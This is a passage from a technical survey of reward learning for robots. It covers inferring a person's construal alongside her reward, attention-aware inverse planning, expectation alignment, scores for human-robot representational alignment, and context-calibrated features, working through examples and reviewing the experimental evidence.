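FLEX was tested on slow movements of rigid objects, where an object's name and position cover most of what people care about. Its developers expect fast movements and soft objects to need something besides language. For example, a person would struggle to describe in a sentence how a tablecloth should hang as the arm lays it. Peng and colleagues raise a similar concern about LGA, which needs features that a program can pick out in an image and a person can put into words.

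In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, a person edits a virtual scene through a headset, moving objects instead of naming them. She can also change an object's state, for instance by swapping an empty cup for a full one. If she arranges the scene so that the robot's motion is only just acceptable, that could show how much the preference matters to her, though the researchers have not yet tried to learn weights this way.

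Even features that are easy to name depend on good labels. FLEX can generalize only to properties that appear in its description of the scene. If the description does not list a phone as electronic, the robot will carry coffee over it. The simulator supplied correct descriptions, but a robot in a home would have to produce them from its cameras. When Peng and colleagues tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the robot usually completed its two tasks. Most failures occurred because the vision software detected an object but could not describe it well.

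## Inferring what a person wants when they see the task differently

A robot can measure everything a person cares about and still misread her, because she may be wrong about what she can do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is walking through a city to get a coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows which doors are open will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

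Situational confidence would not reveal this mistake. Alice does exactly what someone who preferred fast food would do, so β would be high.

A construal is the simplified picture of a task that a person plans with. People simplify because planning takes effort, and simplifying often does no harm. Alice's construal treats every building as an obstacle, which works well unless her destination is behind one.

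### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Let T be the true rules of the task, meaning the probability of each outcome of each action. The standard method assumes that the person plans with T and asks which reward R best explains her path:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R)

Rane and colleagues let the person plan with other rules, T̃, and infer both unknowns at once:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

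To find out what she wants, the robot adds up the probabilities for each reward over all the construals.

Suppose the robot watches three of Alice's walks. On the first, the bakery opens onto the street and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard and she gets fast food. Assume she picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time when both places seem reachable, and always gets fast food when the bakery seems out of reach.

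| Explanation | Probability of the three walks |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the unlocked buildings | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers the bakery, does not know | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Prefers fast food, knows | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Prefers fast food, does not know | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

A robot that assumes she has this knowledge compares only the first and third rows, and assigns a 95 per cent probability to her preferring fast food. If the robot instead considers all four rows, starting with equal probability for each, it assigns a 91 per cent probability to her preferring the bakery.

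The joint method needs the first walk. With only the two courtyard walks, it would still favour fast food, with a probability of about 65 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent for the standard method.

### How large the loss can be

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much true reward a robot can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · d

|R|max is the size of the largest reward. The mismatch d compares the true probabilities of what happens next with the ones the person plans with. It adds up the differences for each action in each situation and takes the largest total, which can be anything from 0 to 2. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

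Doubling the largest reward or the mismatch doubles the limit. The discount factor has a stronger effect, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² rises from 90 at γ = 0.9 to 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which studies learners whose expert acts under different rules, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on another type of car. Both papers call the bound tight, but the example that Viano and colleagues use to show this confirms only that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, not that it can grow as fast with γ as the formula allows. In that example, the largest reward is 1 and the loss is γ/(1 − γ) · d, which is a tenth of the limit when γ is 0.9 and a hundredth when γ is 0.99.

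The limit is too loose to be useful for Alice. She believes she would stay outside if she tried to walk into the unlocked building, when in fact she would get in, so d has its maximum value of 2. If the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 180. But total reward must then lie between −10 and 10, so the loss cannot exceed 20. An upper limit also cannot show that any loss occurs, so Rane and colleagues turned to simulations.

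### Three mazes and four kinds of demonstrator

In the simulations, Alice's city is a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several large blue blocks. Some blocks have notches, light blue squares that a person can walk through. Demonstrators either understand the notches or treat each block as solid, and they prefer either the pink goal or the yellow one. Each of the four kinds of demonstrator walks through three mazes, which gives twelve paths.

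The hard case is a demonstrator who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. She can reach the pink goal in one maze, but in the other two the only way to it is through a notch, so she goes to the yellow goal instead. The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When the demonstrator understood notches, the two methods did equally well.

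Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. For each demonstrator, participants said whether she had realized that she could walk through notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow.

| Did the demonstrator understand notches? | Preferred goal | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pink | 99% |
| No | Pink | 70% |
| Yes | Yellow | 98% |
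| No | Yellow | 98% |

Even in the hard case, people did much better than guessing (p < 0.001), though three in ten got it wrong. Their judgements of preference correlated more strongly with the joint method's (0.970, p = 0.029) than with the standard method's (0.757, p = 0.242). These p-values correspond to only four data points, one for each kind of demonstrator, so the comparison of the correlations is weak evidence.

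The instructions also helped participants considerably by explaining that people might not be paying attention to notches, and that a goal could then seem inaccessible. The study therefore shows that most people can reason about someone else's construal once they know what that person might have overlooked, but not that they would have thought of the notches unprompted. The joint method had the same help, because the researchers had programmed in the two possible construals. They acknowledge that a hard-coded list would not be enough in a real setting, where there are countless details a person might ignore.

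### Why this is not a missing feature

The person and the robot in the mazes disagree about what happens when someone walks into a light blue square. The robot already has the features the person cares about, because the reward depends only on which goal she reaches, and both of them can tell pink from yellow. The teaching risk is therefore zero. The paper's title is misleading because "concept alignment" sounds like giving the robot those features.

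The robot could try to explain this disagreement with an extra feature. For example, a strong dislike of walking through buildings would explain Alice's walks just as well as ignorance of the unlocked doors. But the robot should leave her alone if she dislikes the route, and tell her the doors are unlocked if she doesn't know.

The method infers the person's concepts and her values together, and each inference depends on the other, although the word "prerequisite" also suggests that the concepts should come first. In the example of the three walks, the two courtyard walks alone make it 69 per cent likely that Alice doesn't know about the unlocked buildings. Adding the walk to the street-side bakery raises this to 95 per cent, because it shows that she likes the bakery, so something other than dislike must explain why she avoided it. The robotics proposal instead aligns the representation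 before learning any reward weights. Rane and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that a robot which never considers the person's construal can get her values badly wrong.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

An extra reward cannot always replace a construal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated drivers who plan with only some of the objects on the road. A driver's construal is the set of objects she attends to. She tends to choose a small set that leads to a good plan, but biases also affect her choice. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may habitually ignore ice.

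In one test, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice had to pass between traffic cones. Ice could make the car slip sideways, but she planned as if it could not. The researchers gave a standard method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and adjust the amount of random error and the discount factor. The fitted driver was still a poor match. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes never reached the goal.

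Banerjee and colleagues could often infer the biases themselves from how drivers behaved. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, their estimates were good for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers biased to ignore parked cars usually paid attention to them, so the bias had little effect on their driving. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, using about 12 minutes of driving from each driver.

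None of these drivers was a person, and the method assumes that the observer already knows the reward. It infers only the driver's construal, which reward learning normally leaves out. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring the reward and the construal together to future work. They also assume that a driver keeps one construal throughout, although a real driver may notice the ice once the car starts to slide.

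### When the person writes the reward

A person who misunderstands a task can also write the wrong reward for it herself. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot facing two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches, so she rewards the robot for pressing the wrong one. She would reject a suggestion to reward the other switch, because she believes that switch leads to the unsafe state.

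Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no reward is right in both the person's picture of the task and the robot's. They conclude that the robot should look for her expectations, meaning which states she expects it to reach or avoid, rather than her one "true" reward, because her expectations still make sense when the rules differ from what she thought.

The proof depends on what can be rewarded. In the example, the robot cannot act after pressing a switch, so the reward applies to the press itself. A reward for reaching the safe state would be correct whichever switch leads there. The theorem shows only that such conflicts can arise, not that they are common. The example suggests that rewarding outcomes instead of actions would avoid some of them.

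Their algorithm works backwards from the written reward:

1. It finds the best plans for that reward according to the person's picture of the task. A state that every such plan visits may be one she wants the robot to reach, and a state that none of them visits may be one she wants it to avoid.
2. It looks for a plan that satisfies all these possible expectations under the true rules.
3. If there is no such plan, it asks her about a state that causes a conflict, for example whether the robot really needs to avoid it. It then updates the list and tries again.

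The researchers tested this in five kinds of grid world. In one, the robot could use a moving walkway that the person didn't know about. The algorithm asked between 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, the method from the lava example, violated between about one and six expectations on average. But that method could not ask questions, and the new algorithm's lack of violations follows from its assumptions. It was given an exact model of how the person pictured the task, and a computer answered every question correctly.

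In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) relax the first assumption by giving the robot a set of possible pictures instead of one. They describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She has never heard of the metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and she may want to see both. She doesn't mention them because she thinks they are unavoidable. If the robot sends her by metro, she will reach the museum but may miss sights she wanted to see.

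Tulli and colleagues' robot lists each place that every route passes through in at least one of the person's possible pictures of the task. If its own route cannot include all these places, it asks which ones matter, choosing questions so that it can expect to ask few of them. In three of the four types of 8-by-8 grid, it needed about 3 questions, compared with about 12 when it asked about every place on the list. In the fourth type, both approaches needed about 3. These tests also used simulated people, and Tulli and colleagues say user studies are the next step.

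### Feedback on what the person thinks happened

People can also be wrong about what a robot has already done. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A learner that treats this approval as correct learns to hold its hand in front of the ball.

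Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting an evaluator's feedback as a response to what she believes she saw. They model her score as the usual weighted sum of features, but use the features she believes were present. When the hand is in front of the ball, the true value of "grasped" is 0 and the believed value is 1. If the learner knows this, it correctly learns from her approval that grasping is good.

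Even a robot that knows her beliefs perfectly may still be unable to infer what she wants. Suppose she always believes that a grasped ball is also held gently. The robot can then learn from her scores the combined value of grasping and gentleness but not the value of each, which matters because it may be able to do one without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that is really possible is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes she has seen.

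Nobody has an exact list of the features a person uses or of her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can be used instead if a linear formula translates it into her features in a way that respects her beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such a set, but they have not tested this.

### Do human-like representations help machines learn values?

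The methods so far model one person's mistaken or incomplete picture of the task. Another approach is to give the machine a representation similar to the ones people generally have. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether this makes values easier to learn. For example, a robot scolded for stealing candy should also avoid actions that people consider similar, without having to try each one.

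The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. One group of people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty. Twenty language models also rated the same pairs for similarity. A simple learner then used one model's similarity scores as its fixed representation. It repeatedly chose from ten actions and received approximately the human rating of its choice as feedback. After 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

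Learners did better on the new morality choices when their model's similarity scores were closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.63. For eight of the other nine scales, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.61. For the ninth, the difficulty of an action, human-like representations gave no significant benefit on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person.

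The results during learning were less clear. On four scales, including morality, learners with more human-like representations chose slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions were rated only just below 50, and that the same learners chose far fewer of the worst actions.

Some other property of the better models could explain the correlations across the 20 models, so the researchers ran two further tests. When they gradually shifted each model's similarity scores towards people's, every model's performance improved. They also tried a representation based only on the length of each description. Its average morality score on new actions was 51.6, compared with 71.3 for the human similarity ratings. So the benefit seems to come from the similarity judgements. But people may rate two actions as similar partly because both are wrong, much as preferences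 may have influenced the answers to SIRL's similarity queries. In that case, the representation already contains some of the values that the learner is supposed to discover.

The effect was much weaker in chatbots. Wynn and colleagues gave nine of them, including GPT-4o, the list of actions and past ratings as text and asked them to choose. The correlation between human-like similarity scores and the average morality rating was only 0.1 (p = 0.013). Most of the chatbots averaged less than one immoral choice per run, so there was little room for improvement. The ratings were averaged over English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the study does not test whether a machine can learn the values of one unusual person.

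Training a language model on one value can also change others. For example, training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained four models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each change affected 66 values. They then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were.

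Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted this (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when acting on the values predicted it much better (0.45). Two values that sound unrelated to a person may therefore be closely linked in a model. Liu and colleagues did not compare the models' representations with people's similarity judgements, so it is unknown whether a more human-like model would spread values in ways that people expect.

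## The case for aligning representations before learning reward weights

Feature traces and similarity queries teach a robot what to represent before it learns how much each feature counts. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues recommend this order for robot learning in general. They reviewed over 100 papers and concluded that many failures come from a mismatch between the robot's representation and the person's. They expect that teaching the representation first and the task afterwards will take less human input overall, because a representation is smaller than a task and several tasks can share it.

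### Four requirements and a score

Bobu and colleagues ask four things of a representation:

1. It captures everything relevant to the task, so that some reward built on it expresses what the person wants. A cleaning robot that measures only how much dust it collects can score highly by dumping dust and sweeping it up again.
2. It captures nothing irrelevant, which would invite spurious correlations.
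3. The person can teach it with little time and effort.
4. People can understand it.

A single score covers the first three:

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖F φ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

φ_R(s) and φ_H(s) are the numbers that the robot and the person use to describe a situation s. The linear map F estimates each of the person's numbers as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term is the squared error of the best F, summed over all situations. The second term subtracts λ for each number in the robot's representation, to discourage irrelevant ones.

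The map is linear because of the third requirement. A flexible neural network could recover the person's features from a much messier representation, but it would need many labelled examples from her. The fourth requirement has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues expect to meet it with almost no extra work, because a robot that knows F can show the person situations labelled with its estimate of her features. She would still need to understand the labels, perhaps with the help of words or pictures.

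### The score on four situations

Suppose a person describes each situation by two features, closeness to the laptop and closeness to herself, each of which is 0 or 1. The four possible situations are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

A robot that measures only closeness to the laptop gets the first feature exactly right. Its best estimate of the second is half its laptop measurement, which gives squared errors of 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, or 1.5 in total. A robot that measures both features, plus closeness to a bowl, has an error of 0, because F need not depend on the bowl measurement.

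| What the robot represents | Error | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1.5 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Laptop, person and bowl | 0 | −0.3 | −3 |
| Laptop and person | 0 | −0.2 | −2 |
| One code number: 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 1.07 | −1.17 | −2.07 |

The robot in the last row numbers the four situations in order. Its single number contains all the information in the person's two features, but no linear map can fully recover those features from it.

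The first two robots swap ranks when λ passes 0.75. λ sets how bad an irrelevant feature is compared with a missing one. It has no natural value, and Bobu and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. For example, counting every situation twice would double the laptop-only robot's error to 3 but leave the penalty for extra features unchanged. At λ = 1, its score would then be −4, and it would again rank below the robot with the bowl. If λ were above 1.5 in the original example, the laptop-only robot would outrank the one with exactly the person's two features.

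Unlike the teaching risk, this score does not depend on the reward weights. The laptop-only robot has a teaching risk of 0 if the person cares only about the laptop and 1 if she cares only about herself, but its error is 1.5 in both cases. A designer can therefore use the score before anyone knows the weights, but the score does not measure how much harm a mismatch will do. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical method for finding the representation with the highest score.

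### Three premises

The argument for teaching features first has three premises:

- Weights cannot make up for a missing feature.
- Feedback about whole behaviours confounds features with weights.
- Different people and tasks can share features even when their weights differ.

The premise about missing features follows from the definition of misspecified features. How much a better representation helps in practice depends on how well people teach it. Bobu and colleagues report that in the feature-trace experiments, well-taught features had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but noisy ones lost this advantage.

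This premise also does not settle whether a robot should learn features or weights first. Peng and colleagues write that a robot must determine which features are relevant before it determines how to use them. But their method, ALGAE, learns weights for its current features before it looks for a missing one, and situational confidence also needs candidate weights. In both cases the robot has to try some weights to discover that its features are wrong, though it should not trust those weights.

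The confounding is easiest to see when an owner's reward penalizes closeness to the laptop and closeness to the person equally. A network trained on her choices might learn only the average of the two, which would predict those choices perfectly. A new owner who cares only about the laptop would prefer a path with laptop and person closeness values of (0.2, 0.8) to one with (0.8, 0.2), but the robot could not tell them apart because both average 0.5. The first owner's choices could not have revealed this problem. Confounding could affect her too if her choices also fit an irrelevant feature, as in the experiments on causal confusion.

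However, a robot can reduce the confounding without a separate stage. Hwang and colleagues attached reasons to preferences, which reduced the confounding and made performance on new tasks up to twice as good as the baselines'. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which of two examples they prefer and which features of an example they like. In tests with images and text, this led to accurate rewards after fewer comparisons. These results support asking people about features, but not necessarily before the robot learns any weights.

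Reuse is a better argument for a separate stage, because a person can teach the features once and use them for later preferences. Suppose teaching the features takes 300 answers and reduces the answers needed for each preference from 100 to 10. The person would have given 330 answers instead of 300 after three preferences, but 340 instead of 400 after four. Someone who wants one fixed behaviour from her robot would do better to skip the feature stage, unless other people have already taught the features, as SIRL's user study suggests they can.

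But sharing makes it harder to leave out irrelevant features. For a robot with several users, Bobu and colleagues suggest combining everyone's features, aligning with each person separately, or starting with the combined list and then specializing it. If ten people share two features and each has one more of their own, the combined list has 12 features, nine of which are irrelevant to each person.

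A fixed list of features also makes the weights easier to learn. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), the designer settles the features first and then fits a linear reward to people's comparisons. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a boundary, so the region of possible weights shrinks. If the features changed partway through, the designer would have to redraw all the earlier boundaries.

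### Would enough varied data be simpler?

With enough varied examples, a large network could learn both the features and the weights from raw observations, so nobody would have to teach it features. Bobu and colleagues accept this in principle. In the experiments on feature traces, learning both from demonstrations eventually worked for a reward with a single feature.

They reply that good performance across a wide range of conditions can take thousands of demonstrations for each task. Videos from the internet or data from a robot's earlier jobs are easier to collect, but nobody can guarantee that they represent the next owner. Training on many related tasks lets a robot adapt to a new one with little data, but someone then has to choose training tasks that cover what owners will want, which is much like choosing features.

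The data must also vary enough to separate features that usually occur together. Data from many homes could do this, so the objection is strong for preferences that many people share. It is much weaker for a preference that only one owner has, because she would have to supply the variety herself.

### What pretrained models already contain

A robot may not need its owner to supply the features if a large pretrained model already contains them. The 2025 survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* describes how pretrained representations for robots have moved from general visual features towards ones that preserve physical states, interactions between objects and the effects of actions. These are much closer to what a person might care about than colours and textures are.

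Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from image recognition. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people saw three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out. Most vision models had representations quite unlike people's, but a linear map learned from the human choices could greatly reduce the gap, so the models already contained much of the relevant information in an accessible form. The score for robots requires the same kind of map. The adjusted representations also did better on other vision tasks.

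But the researchers used human judgements to create the map before training on those other tasks. Pretraining greatly reduced the work in the first stage but did not eliminate it. RAPL likewise needed people's rankings to adjust its pretrained encoder.

A pretrained model's features also depend on how it was trained. Robotics researchers who learn rewards from videos mostly train the encoder to estimate how many frames remain until the goal, according to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026). Suppose an arm can deliver a mug in 30 frames by passing over a laptop, or in 45 frames by going around it. This training requires the encoder to represent the mug's progress but does little to make it represent how close the mug is to the laptop. A reward based on the remaining time would favour the 30-frame path.

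*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes getting rewards with less effort from the visual encoder inside a robot's existing control model. The goal is the encoder's representation of successful end states from demonstrations people have already given. This could work well for checking whether the mug has arrived. But the end state can look the same whichever path the arm took, so it may contain no evidence about the laptop.

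Pretrained models also have trouble with the more basic task of recognizing that a human hand and a robot gripper are doing the same thing. *HARP-VLA* (2026) compared paired videos of people and robots and found that the model's representations of the two often matched poorly until additional training brought them substantially closer together. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) adds that matching whole videos may not be enough, because a frame of a hand reaching for a cup may be paired with one of a gripper putting it down. Its method matches individual frames by their position in the video and their visual similarity.

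In these two papers, "alignment" means a correspondence between human and robot bodies, not agreement about what matters. A robot could match every human movement correctly and still have no information about its owner's concern for the laptop. Pretrained models are a good source of candidate features, but the robot still needs evidence from a person to select among them.

### A human representation that nobody can observe

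Calculating the alignment score requires φ_H, the person's features, which no instrument can measure directly. Researchers can calculate the score in simulations because they choose those features. With real people, they have to infer φ_H from answers to questions, such as similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that brain representations also change with attention, repetition and context, so any single φ_H is a simplification.

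Even when researchers have both representations, they can disagree about how similar the two are. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that carry the same two signals. One uses 99 per cent of its neurons for the first signal, and the other uses 99 per cent for the second. Under linear regression, which the robot score uses, the systems count as identical. Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between situations in each system, they count as very different.

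The four situations from earlier can show the size of this disagreement. Suppose the robot's first number is ten times the laptop feature and its second is the person feature, while the human representation multiplies only the person feature by ten.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | How well a linear map turns one representation into the other | Error of 0 |
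| RSA | Correlation between the two sets of distances | −0.49 |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Similarities between situations, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.02 |

For a linear reward, regression is the most relevant measure, because the weights can undo any scaling. But the other two measures point to a practical problem. A learner with little data and a preference for small weights will rely mostly on the laptop feature, because small weights on it have large effects. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using several measures.

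A good score on any of these measures would not guarantee good behaviour. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that systems with different representations can produce the same outputs, and systems with similar representations can produce different ones. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns that such measures may track concepts with little bearing on the task. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found a U-shaped relationship, in which models with representations very similar or very dissimilar to people's learned well from a few examples and those in between did worse. The study did not involve robots learning rewards, but its result is a reason to test the robot's behaviour as well as its representation.

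The person's representation may also be a poor one for the robot to copy. She may not know that a door is unlocked or that a pan is hot. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with useful information should teach it to her, and that the two could build a shared representation when neither has a complete one. Bobu's *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* likewise describes alignment as a joint search for a common representation.

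The score does not capture this idea. If the robot measures the pan's temperature and the person has never thought about it, the extra feature lowers the score by λ without reducing the error. A robot designed to maximize the score would therefore drop the temperature feature. It would get credit for the feature only after the person had learned to use it too.

### When context changes what matters

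A list of features can work in one situation and fail in another. Few people mind a robot arm passing close to a cold stove, but most would want it to stay away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that a person's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters for safety.

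A weighted sum of separate features for closeness and fullness cannot express a preference for keeping a cup away from a laptop only when the cup is full. Suppose a robot arm can carry the cup along a short path with a closeness to the laptop of 0.8, or take a detour with a closeness of 0.2 and a time penalty of 0.3. If the weight on closeness is w, the total penalty is 0.8w for the short path and 0.2w + 0.3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour only if w is above 0.5. Someone who wants the detour with a full cup and the short path with an empty one needs w to be both above and below 0.5. Adding fullness as a feature would not help, because it would increase both penalties by the same amount.

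Forsey-Smerek and colleagues replace each such feature with a calibrated feature, a small network that takes in the original feature and the whole state and returns an adjusted value. In the example, it could return closeness multiplied by fullness. With w = 1 and a full cup, the penalty is 0.8 for the short path and 0.5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. When the cup is empty, the penalties are 0 and 0.3, so the robot takes the short path with the same weight.

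To train the network, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which it better respects a particular feature. For distance from the laptop, she might choose a state with an empty cup over one with a full cup close to the laptop. She can also call the two equal, for example because the stove is off in both. These answers teach the network when a feature stops mattering. Training takes the same form as it does for feature traces. The robot then freezes the calibrated features and learns a linear reward from ordinary preference questions.

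In simulation, a robot arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. The researchers compared calibrated features with representations trained on the preferences of 1, 10, 25 or 50 simulated people by measuring how well the robot learned ten new rewards.

When context affected only one feature, calibrated features beat the best alternative in every test, by up to 15% after five to ten preference questions. They could match its accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions. When context affected all three features, the calibrated features still did better, but by less.

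This comparison favoured calibrated features in several ways. The true rewards were linear in context-adjusted features, which is the form the method assumes. In the tests with one affected feature, the robot knew which one, so all 100 training questions could be about that feature. The representation trained on 50 people used only two questions per person.

Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each feature, then rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, without knowing which was which. They rated every trained version above the original, and the version trained on 50 answers above the one trained on 25 (both p < 0.05). Ratings levelled off after 50 answers. Participants judged the learned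 features on a screen, so the study does not show how much a robot's behaviour would improve.

It does show a limit on reuse. For distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same relationship, and the other six described five different ones. For distance from the stove, seven roughly agreed, and the other five each wanted something different. People can share the feature "distance from the stove" but may each have to teach the robot how heat should change it, which would take perhaps 50 answers per feature.

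The method also made mistakes when context varied continuously. In the simulations, it did not fully learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty, because randomly chosen questions rarely covered those cases. The method can only adjust features the robot already has, so it cannot add a missing one.

### Learning features and weights together

Even if a robot needs evidence about features, it could keep revising them while it learns the reward weights. What a person wants can be evidence about how she sees the task, as in the example of Alice and the bakery, where the robot jointly infers construals and rewards. A robot that finalizes its representation before learning the weights cannot use that evidence to correct it.

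Learning features while also learning how to combine them is hard. Bobu and colleagues made this argument for feature traces, and it is still the main argument for learning the features first.

While choosing settings for their simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared freezing the representation before learning the reward with adjusting the two together. Freezing worked best for calibrated features, which people teach directly. For representations trained on preferences, freezing made little difference with five to ten questions, but with more questions the robot did better if it kept adjusting the representation along with the reward.

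Whether to freeze a robot's features before learning reward weights seems to depend on how the robot learned those features. If a person taught them directly and well, updating them from a handful of preference answers is more likely to damage than improve them. Features learned from other people's preferences are a first guess that the new owner's answers can improve. The feature set also need not stay frozen, since a robot can add a feature, as FERL does, when its existing ones can't explain a person's correction.
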